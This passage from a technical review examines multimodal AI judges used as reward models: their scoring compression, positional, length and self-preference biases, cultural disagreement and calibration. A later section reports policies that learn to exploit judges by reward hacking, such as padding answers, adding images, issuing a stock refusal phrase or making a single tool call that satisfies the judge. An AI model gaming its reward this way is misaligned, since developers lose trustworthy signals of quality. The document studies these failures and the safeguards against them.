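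Compression is more harmful than the table suggests. If the judge gives whole-number scores, smaller gaps mean more ties. Random errors also don't shrink with the real differences, so they make up more of what the policy learns from.

### Early evidence from GPT-4V

The idea that judges rank better than they score goes back to *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, February 2024), which compared 11 multimodal models with human judges on 14 kinds of visual task. The models scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose between two answers, and ranked whole batches. These models are long out of date, but later studies still use the benchmark. The last column of the table measures how many edits it takes to turn the judge's ranking into the human one, so lower is better.

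| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, ties included | Agreement on pairs, ties left out | Distance from human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models did fairly well on pairs and poorly on scoring and batch ranking, but the three measures aren't directly comparable. If scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of 0.49 means that the judge would put two randomly chosen answers in the right order about 66% of the time. That is worse than the 77.3% for pairs, but the gap is much smaller than it looks. Leaving out ties also makes the pairs easier, because it removes those that people found too close to call.

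The agreement on pairs is also weak evidence of how well GPT-4V judged the images. When it judged a smaller sample of answers without seeing the image, it agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, excluding ties, but its correlation with human scores fell to 0.299. The answers came from six different models, so GPT-4V may have recognized the better one by its style, as may also have happened in M-JudgeBench.

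Some of the trouble with batches was a failure to follow instructions. When the prompt contained a sequence such as "ABCD", one LLaVA model copied it as its ranking in 88.2% of replies. GPT-4V was also less consistent on batches. It gave the same verdict in more than half of six runs for 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of single answers and 41.8% of batches. Part of that drop is expected, because a ranking can vary in many more ways than a choice between two answers.

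### Three newer judges against human scores

In April 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic-7B, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on the scoring part of this benchmark. The judges scored 5,717 answers using a prompt that described each of the five scores. They matched the human score exactly for 32% to 34% of answers and missed it by two points or more for 24% to 30%.

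A judge that gave every answer a 4 would have matched the human score 31% of the time and been within one point 76% of the time, which is as close as the best of the three judges came. The real judges' scores do carry some information, since they correlate with the human scores at 0.30 to 0.46. The next table gives each judge's average score for answers at each human score.

| Human score | Answers | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
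|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 707 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,263 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1,791 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1,314 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

All three judges' average scores rise with the human scores but span a much narrower range. LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 gave the worst answers about 3 on average. Phi-4 gave 47% of these answers a 4 or a 5, while Gemini gave 17% of them those scores.

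A threshold of 4 would therefore let a lot of bad answers through. People gave 24% of all the answers a 1 or a 2. Among the answers that each judge scored at least 4, the share would still be 18% with Phi-4, 15% with LLaVA-Critic and 10% with Gemini. With Gemini, the threshold would also exclude a quarter of the answers that people gave a 5.

The human scores may explain part of the mismatch. Each came from a single annotator, and another person might well have chosen a different number. If some of the 1s were harsh or careless, even a perfect judge would score those answers higher on average.

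### How wide the uncertainty is

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far a developer can trust a single score. They used conformal prediction, a technique that makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. They split the answers in half at random. On one half, they learnt how the judge's probabilities for the five scores relate to the human score, and how wide a range has to be to contain the human score 90% of the time. They then checked the ranges on the other half.

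The ranges had to be 2.85 points wide for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4, on a scale from 1 to 5 that spans only 4 points. A typical range might run from 2 to 5, from which a developer could learn only that the answer probably isn't terrible. The developer could give that range without a judge, because 89% of all the human scores fall within it.

The width of the ranges varied with the task. LLaVA-Critic's ranges were 2.08 points wide on questions about the aesthetic quality of images and 3.50 on infographics. On Polaris, a collection of 8,726 image captions, they were 0.68 points wide, about 4.5 times narrower than on the first benchmark. Polaris contains only one task and averages the scores of several annotators. Kumar and colleagues take the difference as evidence that label quality and task difficulty matter more than the judge.

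That is partly right, but Polaris also has many captions that are easy to score. LLaVA-Critic gave the same score as people on 99.6% of the captions that people gave a 1, and on no more than 64.2% at any other score. Its overall match of 80.9% is possible only if people gave a 1 to nearly half the captions or more. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from captions that are obviously wrong. The choice of judge still matters. On a subset of the same captions, Phi-4's ranges were 3.60 points wide.

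### Ranking answers to the same question

Kumar and colleagues claim in their title that these judges can rank but cannot score. Their main example is a set of chart questions, where LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation with people (0.507) but needed ranges 3.08 points wide. They sensibly recommend comparing answers in pairs for such tasks, but they didn't test this. Their correlations also mix answers to different questions, so a judge can get a good correlation by scoring answers to easy questions high and answers to hard ones low, without being able to tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

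Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem with text answers, using a judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The overall correlation between its scores and the reference labels was 0.47, about the same as Gemini's in the image study. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

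In a separate test with two answers per prompt, the judge achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement when it scored each answer on its own and 61.2% when it compared the two directly. Expected scores might have closed some of that gap by breaking ties. The result covers one kind of text data, but it supports asking a judge to compare answers much more than it supports sorting them by separate scores.

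### Preferences for a position

Comparing answers directly introduces the order effect, which scoring them separately avoids. One of the largest measured effects is in speech. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), models compared two recordings on qualities such as speaking rate and emphasis. SpeechJudge, a model trained to judge how natural speech sounds, was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct recording came second. Qwen2.5-Omni instead favoured the first recording on all five criteria. With images, *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports that its trained judges chose the first answer more often than people did.

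Answer order still affects the verdicts of newer models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares judges of text summaries and counts the comparisons in which swapping the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and chose the second summary both times in 87% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and did not strongly favor either position. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. This is a problem for training, where the answers often differ only slightly.

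But order can't explain every bad result. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) translated VL-RewardBench into 24 other languages and averaged each judge's accuracy over both answer orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets exactly 50% on this measure. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite got only 40.8%, though some of that may be because Laskar and colleagues counted unreadable replies as wrong. GPT-5, also prompted without judge training, averaged 81.3% and was almost as accurate in Kazakh as in English.

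### Preferences for length and for a familiar style

A judge that prefers long answers is not necessarily biased, because longer answers are often more complete and people like them too. A better test for bias is to pad an answer without adding to its meaning. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 do this in 2024, and the average score rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and 0.75 with Gemini. On a five-point scale, both increases are larger than the difference between answers B and C in the rainfall example.

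Later work suggests that whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures preference for padded text answers with an index that is positive when the judge favours the longer answer. Two Gemini models and a Llama model scored between 0.24 and 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. All five chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. In speech, *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that every model tested favoured the longer of two answers that people had rated equal.

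Judges also tend to favour their own writing. This is hard to test because a model that rates its own captions highly may simply write good ones. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 multimodal models each caption 4,500 images, then had every model score every caption. This produced nearly 1.3 million scores, half of them with human captions for reference. The researchers put the judges on a common scale so that a generous judge wouldn't look biased. For each model's captions, they then calculated how many standard deviations its own score lay above the average of all 12 judges.

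All 12 models had results above zero, with or without reference captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest result with references, 3.02, which is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges, about 3.3. This means it scored its own captions far higher than the other judges did, relative to how much the judges usually differ. The result doesn't show the size of the preference in points, but one raw comparison gives a rough idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 80 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave them 69, though some of that gap could be because Gemini gives higher scores in general. Koyama and colleagues also found preferences within model families. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions by other LLaVA models.

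Self-preference is a serious problem for leaderboards that compare different models and for preference data that mixes their answers. In group-relative training, much of the bias cancels because one policy writes every answer and each gets roughly the same bonus. Answers that sound more like the judge still get a slightly larger bonus, and a policy could learn to exploit that, as it could a preference for length.

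### When people disagree with each other

So far, the human score has been treated as correct, even when it came from one person. But on questions of taste, groups of people can disagree consistently. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half of them American in style and half mainland Chinese. Each image comes with an opinion question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. For example, a convenience-store meal suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh and reliable food to many people in China.

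Five American and five Chinese annotators answered every question. Agreement was high within each group (0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The two groups' scores had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture the images showed, so their disagreement was about the evaluation.

Lee and colleagues then tested six models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The judges gave a 1 or a 2 only 6% to 16% of the time. On the 213 items that the Americans rated 2 or lower, they gave a 1 or a 2 at most 24% of the time. The next table shows the average distance between the judges' scores and each group's.

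| Images | Distance from American scores | Distance from Chinese scores |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the judges' scores were much closer to those of the Chinese annotators. That doesn't necessarily mean the judges share Chinese tastes, because the Chinese annotators usually gave these images the higher scores, and a judge that avoids low scores will be closer to whichever group scores higher. The country where a model was developed made little difference, about 0.1 points.

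The researchers tried to change the standard by prompting the judges to answer as an American. The judges followed the instruction in part, and their scores moved in the right direction, but not far enough to reproduce the American standard. Even the most effective version of the prompt produced low scores for only 22% to 27% of the items that Americans disliked. Five of the six judges remained closer to the Chinese scores on Chinese images.

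Showing the judges examples didn't help either. Each prompt in this test included five human-scored images, one for each point on the scale. The share of low scores for Chinese images stayed between 10.9% and 12.7%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges' scores also moved further from the American scores, even when the examples came from American annotators.

Lee and colleagues deliberately chose many items on which the groups would disagree, and ten annotators can't represent two countries. The exact lean may differ with other images. But the study shows that "agreement with people" has no single value on such questions, so a developer has to decide whose judgement the reward should represent. Group-relative training doesn't remove this choice. If a policy draws several celebratory meals, some American and some Chinese, the judge's standard determines which ones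 get positive advantages.

### What swapping, averaging and calibration achieve

Judging each pair in both orders cancels out a judge's preference for one position. If the judge picks whichever answer comes second both times, the result is a tie. That is better than a false preference, but the developer has used two calls without learning which answer is better. Randomising the order takes only one call per pair and stops the position preference from systematically favouring one answer, but the preference still adds noise to the rewards.

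How much swapping the order helps depends on how inconsistent the judge is. In *LCES* (2025), which uses pairwise comparisons to grade essays, Mistral-7B's verdict changed with the order on 51.4% of pairs from one collection. Correcting for order raised its agreement with human grades on that collection from 0.510 to 0.536. The same correction slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's agreement, from 0.664 to 0.658.

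Averaging different judges can reduce the preferences they don't share, which repeated votes from one judge can't remove. Koyama and colleagues report that a weighted combination of models showed less favouritism while agreeing with people about as well as before. But weak judges can make a combination worse. When Kumar and colleagues combined the score probabilities of all three of their judges, the ranges widened from 2.85 points for Gemini alone to 3.14.

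Calibration uses examples with human scores to convert the judge's scores into the scores people would probably give. This can make a threshold more meaningful, for instance by correcting inflated scores on charts. It can't improve the ranking of answers to one question if the same conversion applies to all of them and keeps higher scores higher. It also won't remove a preference for longer answers unless the conversion accounts for length.

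Calibration also cannot supply information that the judge lacks. Phi-4 gives the worst answers a 3, but its scores are only 0.08 points too high on average, so subtracting its average error would change almost nothing. Because its scores have a correlation of 0.30 with human scores, the most accurate conversion from one to the other would move most of them towards the human average of 3.4. The developer would get more accurate scores but could separate good answers from bad ones no better than before.

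Calibrating each kind of task separately is more useful. Kumar and colleagues sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty and calculated the ranges for each level. Once rounded to whole scores, the ranges narrowed from 3.55 to 2.96 points on the easy tasks and widened from 3.63 to 3.78 on the hard ones. A developer could trust the scores on easy tasks more and use pairwise judging or human judges for the rest.

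The 90% coverage is also guaranteed only on average. For answers that people scored 1, LLaVA-Critic's original ranges contained the human score just 53% of the time. Rounding raised this to 89%, but the rounded ranges were 3.75 points wide and excluded almost no scores. These are the most important answers for a filter to catch, so a developer should check the judge on them separately before choosing a threshold.

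## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

A developer can use human labels to check how a judge scores a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the model gives. The model learns to produce answers that the judge scores highly, including those the judge overrates. Scoring errors that were rare in the test can therefore become common during training.

### How rare errors become common

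Suppose a judge overrates 2% of a policy's answers, and an overrated answer always beats the others. The chance that a group of N answers contains at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^N

In best-of-N, this is also the chance that the judge picks an overrated answer. It rises from about 15% for N = 8 to about 73% for N = 64, although a larger N also gives the judge more good answers to choose from.

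Training goes further because it makes overrated answers more frequent. If the judge gives a 5 to an overrated answer and a 3 to each of the other seven in its group, the overrated answer's advantage is about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If each round of training doubles the odds of an overrated answer, the share of overrated answers rises from 2% to about 57% after six rounds.

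The judge's accuracy also falls, although its weights never change. If the judge is wrong only about pairs in which exactly one answer is overrated, it starts out 96% accurate, because about 4% of the policy's pairs are of this kind. After six rounds, 49% are, and the judge is about 51% accurate. It would still score 96% on a test set collected before training, and the average reward would have risen throughout.

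This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the overrated answers share a feature the policy can learn, such as extra length. A person can also deliberately write answers that a judge overrates.

Good instruction-following doesn't prevent any of this, because the model being trained also learns to exploit gaps in the judge's prompt. For example, the GLM team's judges accepted "a correct number between 0 and 10" as an answer.

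### Does a more accurate judge pick better answers?

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of prompted judges. On the original *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the best judges reached 72% in early 2025. The new benchmark adds generated images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks and excludes pairs on which nine judges almost all agreed. Each judge received a detailed rubric and saw every pair in both orders. The figures are percentages of verdicts that match the human preference.

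| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

Training on human preferences helped the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B a good deal. UnifiedReward, which builds on it, scored 59.8% on text to image, but the larger Qwen3-VL-32B still did better without this training. Hu and colleagues suspect that many reward models do poorly because they learnt from images made by older generators. The same problem arises during policy training if the policy's answers become better than those in the reward model's preference data. Newer trained judges have caught up on editing, where *RubricRM* reports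 75.4% for its 9B judge, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4.

To test whether more accurate judges lead to better output, Hu and colleagues had seven prompted judges pick the best of eight answers through knockout tournaments, with two generators on each of four outside tests. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's rose from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning. In every case, judges with higher benchmark accuracy tended to pick better answers, with a correlation above 0.8. With only seven judges, this estimate is imprecise (a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97), but it agrees with the similar correlation for VL-RewardBench.

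Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found no such link. They trained small reward heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models to prefer a real caption to an altered copy in which, for example, a red fence had become blue. The heads for the 2B and 8B models scored 66.9% and 68.2% on VL-RewardBench. The researchers then used each head to choose among 16 answers from an 8B policy, on questions where the policy's most common answer was often wrong. The 2B head beat a majority vote by 10.8 points, while the 8B head beat it by only 7.2. On captions, neither head's choices had fewer invented objects than the policy's ordinary output.

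These results don't really conflict, because Hu and colleagues compared seven different models, while the heads had similar benchmark scores. A benchmark can separate a strong judge from a weak one but be useless for choosing between two similar judges. Judges with similar scores can also apply different standards. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of the original Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points on hallucination pairs from VL-RewardBench.

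Even a good correlation with best-of-N results isn't evidence about long training, because selecting among eight answers doesn't change the policy. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* gives more reason to worry about training. On text to image, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 70.4% of the time when both pictures came from the same generator, as they would in training, and 79.7% when they came from different generators. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. The gap was small or absent on visual reasoning.

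The other finding is a strong preference for answers with images. On reasoning problems, GPT-5 picked the better answer about 88% of the time when that answer included an image and the worse one was only text, but about 39% of the time when the text-only answer was better. A policy trained on these verdicts could raise its reward by adding images whether or not they helped.

*MJ-Bench* describes fine-tuning image generators on feedback from different judges and having people rate the results. The human ratings led to conclusions about the judges similar to the benchmark's. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only image generation.

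### BaseReward's training experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested BaseReward by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with group-relative reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight answers to each question and went through the data once. The questions covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all had known answers, so the researchers could compare four rewards:

- Exact match gave 1 or 0.
- R1-Reward compared the answers in pairs, and each answer received the sum of its preference scores.
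- BaseReward's score served directly as the reward.
- The hybrid gave 1 for an exact match. For any other answer, it used BaseReward's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ.

| Test | Before training | Exact match | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench (general) | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
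| MMStar (general) | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V* (perception) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (conversation) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

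BaseReward alone improved every score except mathematics, which fell by 0.9 points. The drop may be noise, but it is a poor result for a judge that gets 82.7% of the mathematics pairs right on the original Multimodal RewardBench. The hybrid was best or tied for best on eight of the nine tests.

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, BaseReward beat R1-Reward on seven of the nine benchmarks and was slightly behind on MMBench and MathVista, although they write that it won on all of them. A developer who had chosen between the two by Multimodal RewardBench, where R1-Reward leads by more than nine points, would have picked the less useful one. VL-RewardBench, where BaseReward leads by about ten points, would have been the better guide.

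The experiment didn't include an untrained prompted judge, so it can't show whether training the judge was worthwhile. It also made only one pass through the data. Over-optimisation gets worse as training continues, so the run may have ended before it became visible.

Improvement after training also doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts caused it. *AutoRule* (2025) cites work on text models in which rewarding only length did about as well as using a learned reward model. When Li and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on pairs chosen by one of their heads, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Randomly chosen pairs, used as a control, reduced it to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement required no judgement.

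### When the reward rises and quality falls

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments designed to produce this failure. The policies were Qwen3-VL models of four sizes that had to decide whether to answer or refuse a request about an image. One reward depended only on the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for key words from a reference answer. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model not used in this training, compared each trained policy's answers with the answers that policy gave before reinforcement learning.

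| Policy | Reward | Answers that exploited the reward | Average change in quality (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Form only | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 32B | Form only | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 2B | With reference key words | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32B | With reference key words | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the form-only reward, the 2B policy's reward kept rising while the quality of its answers fell. Using a larger policy reduced the damage, but 54.9% of the 32B policy's answers were still worse than before. The reference key words made the average change in quality positive, but 26.4% of the 32B policy's answers still got worse, which a developer tracking only average quality would have missed.

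Training created some of these failures. For both the 2B and 32B policies, exploitation was more common among answers whose reward had gone up than among answers in general. It was also more common on borderline requests, where the right decision was unclear.

These rewards are much cruder than a prompted judge, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a policy would exploit such a judge. The same study used a prompted judge in training only for chart questions, where Qwen3-VL-235B rated how well each answer was grounded in the image. Adding its ratings reduced exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. On the refusal task, adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised exploitation from 25.5% to 27.7%. The researchers conclude that visual checks help only when they are reliable. This is plausible, but the tasks differ and the effects are small. If Qwen3-VL-235B also graded the chart answers,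 some of the apparent improvement could come from the policy learning to write answers that this model favors.

The best evidence that policies exploit prompted judges still comes from developers' reports, such as the GLM team's account of vague answers and the Qwen3-VL team's account of a single tool call that satisfied its judges. There seem to be few controlled experiments that train a multimodal policy against an untrained judge and track both the judge's scores and independent human ratings. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V's labels improved a policy on outside tests, but GPT-4V had labelled all the answers before training began, so the policy couldn't try new answers and discover which ones GPT-4V overrated.

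In multimodal training, policies can also learn to answer from the wording of the question and ignore the image, a problem described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A judge whose score barely drops when the image is swapped would do little to discourage this.

### Weaker judges, related judges and self-judging

A judge weaker than the policy can still be useful, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B was to Qwen3-VL when the judge had reference answers. The 2B reward head also helped an 8B policy, but this was on questions where the policy's usual answer was unreliable. As a policy improves, more of the differences between its answers will be too subtle for a weak judge to detect.

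Smaller judges aren't always weaker, however. According to *MJ-Bench*, small scoring models gave better feedback than open multimodal models on image quality and on whether a picture matched its text, while the multimodal models were better on safety and bias. A developer should therefore compare judges on the task they will be used for.

Judges often come from the same model family as the policy they train. BaseReward and the policy it trained both come from Qwen2.5-VL, and the policy still improved on outside tests. Group-relative training mostly cancels the favouritism that Koyama and colleagues found within model families, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge and policy share. If both misread the 2022 bar in the rainfall chart, the judge will reward the misreading every time. Comparing a related judge with an equally accurate one from another family could isolate this effect,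 but no such experiment seems to have been published.

Self-judging is the extreme case, with one model as both policy and judge. When the answers are text, the judge will probably repeat the policy's mistakes, such as counting six red cars where there are four. Yet self-judging worked in RLAIF-V, where the model checked its answers one claim at a time.

Image generation allows a better division of labour, because some models have one part that generates images and another that interprets them, and the second can supply the reward for the first. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) reports that this improved results on outside tests, especially in depicting two objects and getting colours right.

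*Read It Back* (2026) describes a version that needs no written verdict. The model looks at the generated picture, and the software computes how probable the original prompt is as a description of it. In its simplest form, the reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's T tokens:

reward = (1/T) Σ log P(tokenₜ | picture, earlier tokens)

If the prompt asked for four red cars and the picture shows six, the word "four" becomes less probable and the reward falls. *Read It Back* contrasts this with asking a model for a score, which is sensitive to the judge's calibration and to noise. The method depends almost entirely on comprehension and little on instruction-following, since the model has no criteria to apply or format to follow. But it measures only how well the picture fits the prompt, so a developer who also cares about beauty or safety needs another reward.

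### Safeguards and what they achieve

**Limits on drift.** Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy makes an answer more likely than the starting model did:

adjusted reward = judge's score − β log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π and π₀ have the same meaning as in DPO, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible policy under this formula, it multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose overrated answers start at 2% of the total and score one point higher than all others. Their share rises to 13% with β = 0.5, 53% with β = 0.25 and more than 99% with β = 0.1.

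The penalty applies whether or not an answer deserves its higher score, so a β that holds back overrated answers also holds back better ones. No published experiment seems to isolate how much the penalty helps when a multimodal policy trains on a prompted judge.

How often a model exploits the reward also depends on the training algorithm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other answer lost 1. When the algorithm divided each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, 48% to 53% of answers exploited the reward, depending on the policy's size. When it only subtracted the average reward of the other answers, 67% to 68% did. If one answer in a group of eight finds the phrase, its advantage is 2.65 under the first method and 6 under the second. Dividing by the spread therefore limits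 how much a single extreme score can change the policy, although a smaller training step might do the same.

**Checkable rewards** are the safeguard with the best evidence. In the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues tested, a wrong answer always receives less reward than an exact match, however highly BaseReward scores it. A policy trained with this hybrid scored 64.3 on MathVista, compared with 60.9 when BaseReward supplied the whole reward. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models altogether on tasks with checkable answers, because the policy might exploit them.

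This protection extends only as far as the answer key. In the hybrid, BaseReward alone still decides between two answers that both fail to match the key, and an open-ended description has no key to match. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists some partial substitutes, such as giving the reward model a full reference solution or skipping the update when the policy has misread the image.

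The benefit of using several judges depends on choosing ones that make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges overrates 2% of answers, and an answer wins only if both overrate it. If their mistakes are independent, both overrate just 0.04% of answers, and the chance of finding such an answer among 64 is about 2.5%, compared with 73% for one judge. If one judge overrates half of the answers that the other overrates, the chance is still 47%.

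Zhang and colleagues found that averaging the scores of two reward models worked at least as well on benchmarks as weighting them by their accuracy. They used a single model in the training experiment to save computation, so the effect of averaging on a trained policy is unknown. Asking one judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for combining two models. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, accuracy rose by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini judges and didn't improve for the Qwen3-VL judges.

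**Refreshed judges.** A developer can also update the judge with the policy's latest mistakes. Li and colleagues collected a policy's answers, marked them right or wrong with automatic checks, and retrained a reward head on 3,462 of the resulting pairs. When the new head chose among 16 captions, the share of chosen captions with invented objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than in the policy's ordinary output. The earlier heads had brought no improvement, although they were more accurate on VL-RewardBench, where the new head scored only 61.5%.

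The method also worked for image generation. A head retrained on checked pictures chose images that passed the check 5.4 points more often than random choice, although the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3. In both cases the researchers measured success with the same kind of automatic check that labelled the training pairs, so the gains may not extend to qualities the check doesn't measure. Both experiments also used reward heads to choose among finished answers. For a prompted judge, the equivalent would be to rewrite the prompt around the policy's latest mistakes, as Pan and colleagues did with a fixed set of images.

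**Human audits.** Hu and colleagues conclude that human evaluation remains essential, since even Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with people on 20% to 26% of pairs. Nobody seems to have measured how much regular audits improve a multimodal policy, but a simple calculation shows which answers to check first. If 2% of answers are overrated, a person has to read about 150 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is overrated. If the person instead reads the judge's top choices from groups of 64, 73% of which are overrated, three are enough for a 98% chance. Auditors should therefore start with the answers the judge scores highest, and repeat the check during training, because the policy may find a new way to earn inflated scores after they have fixed the first.
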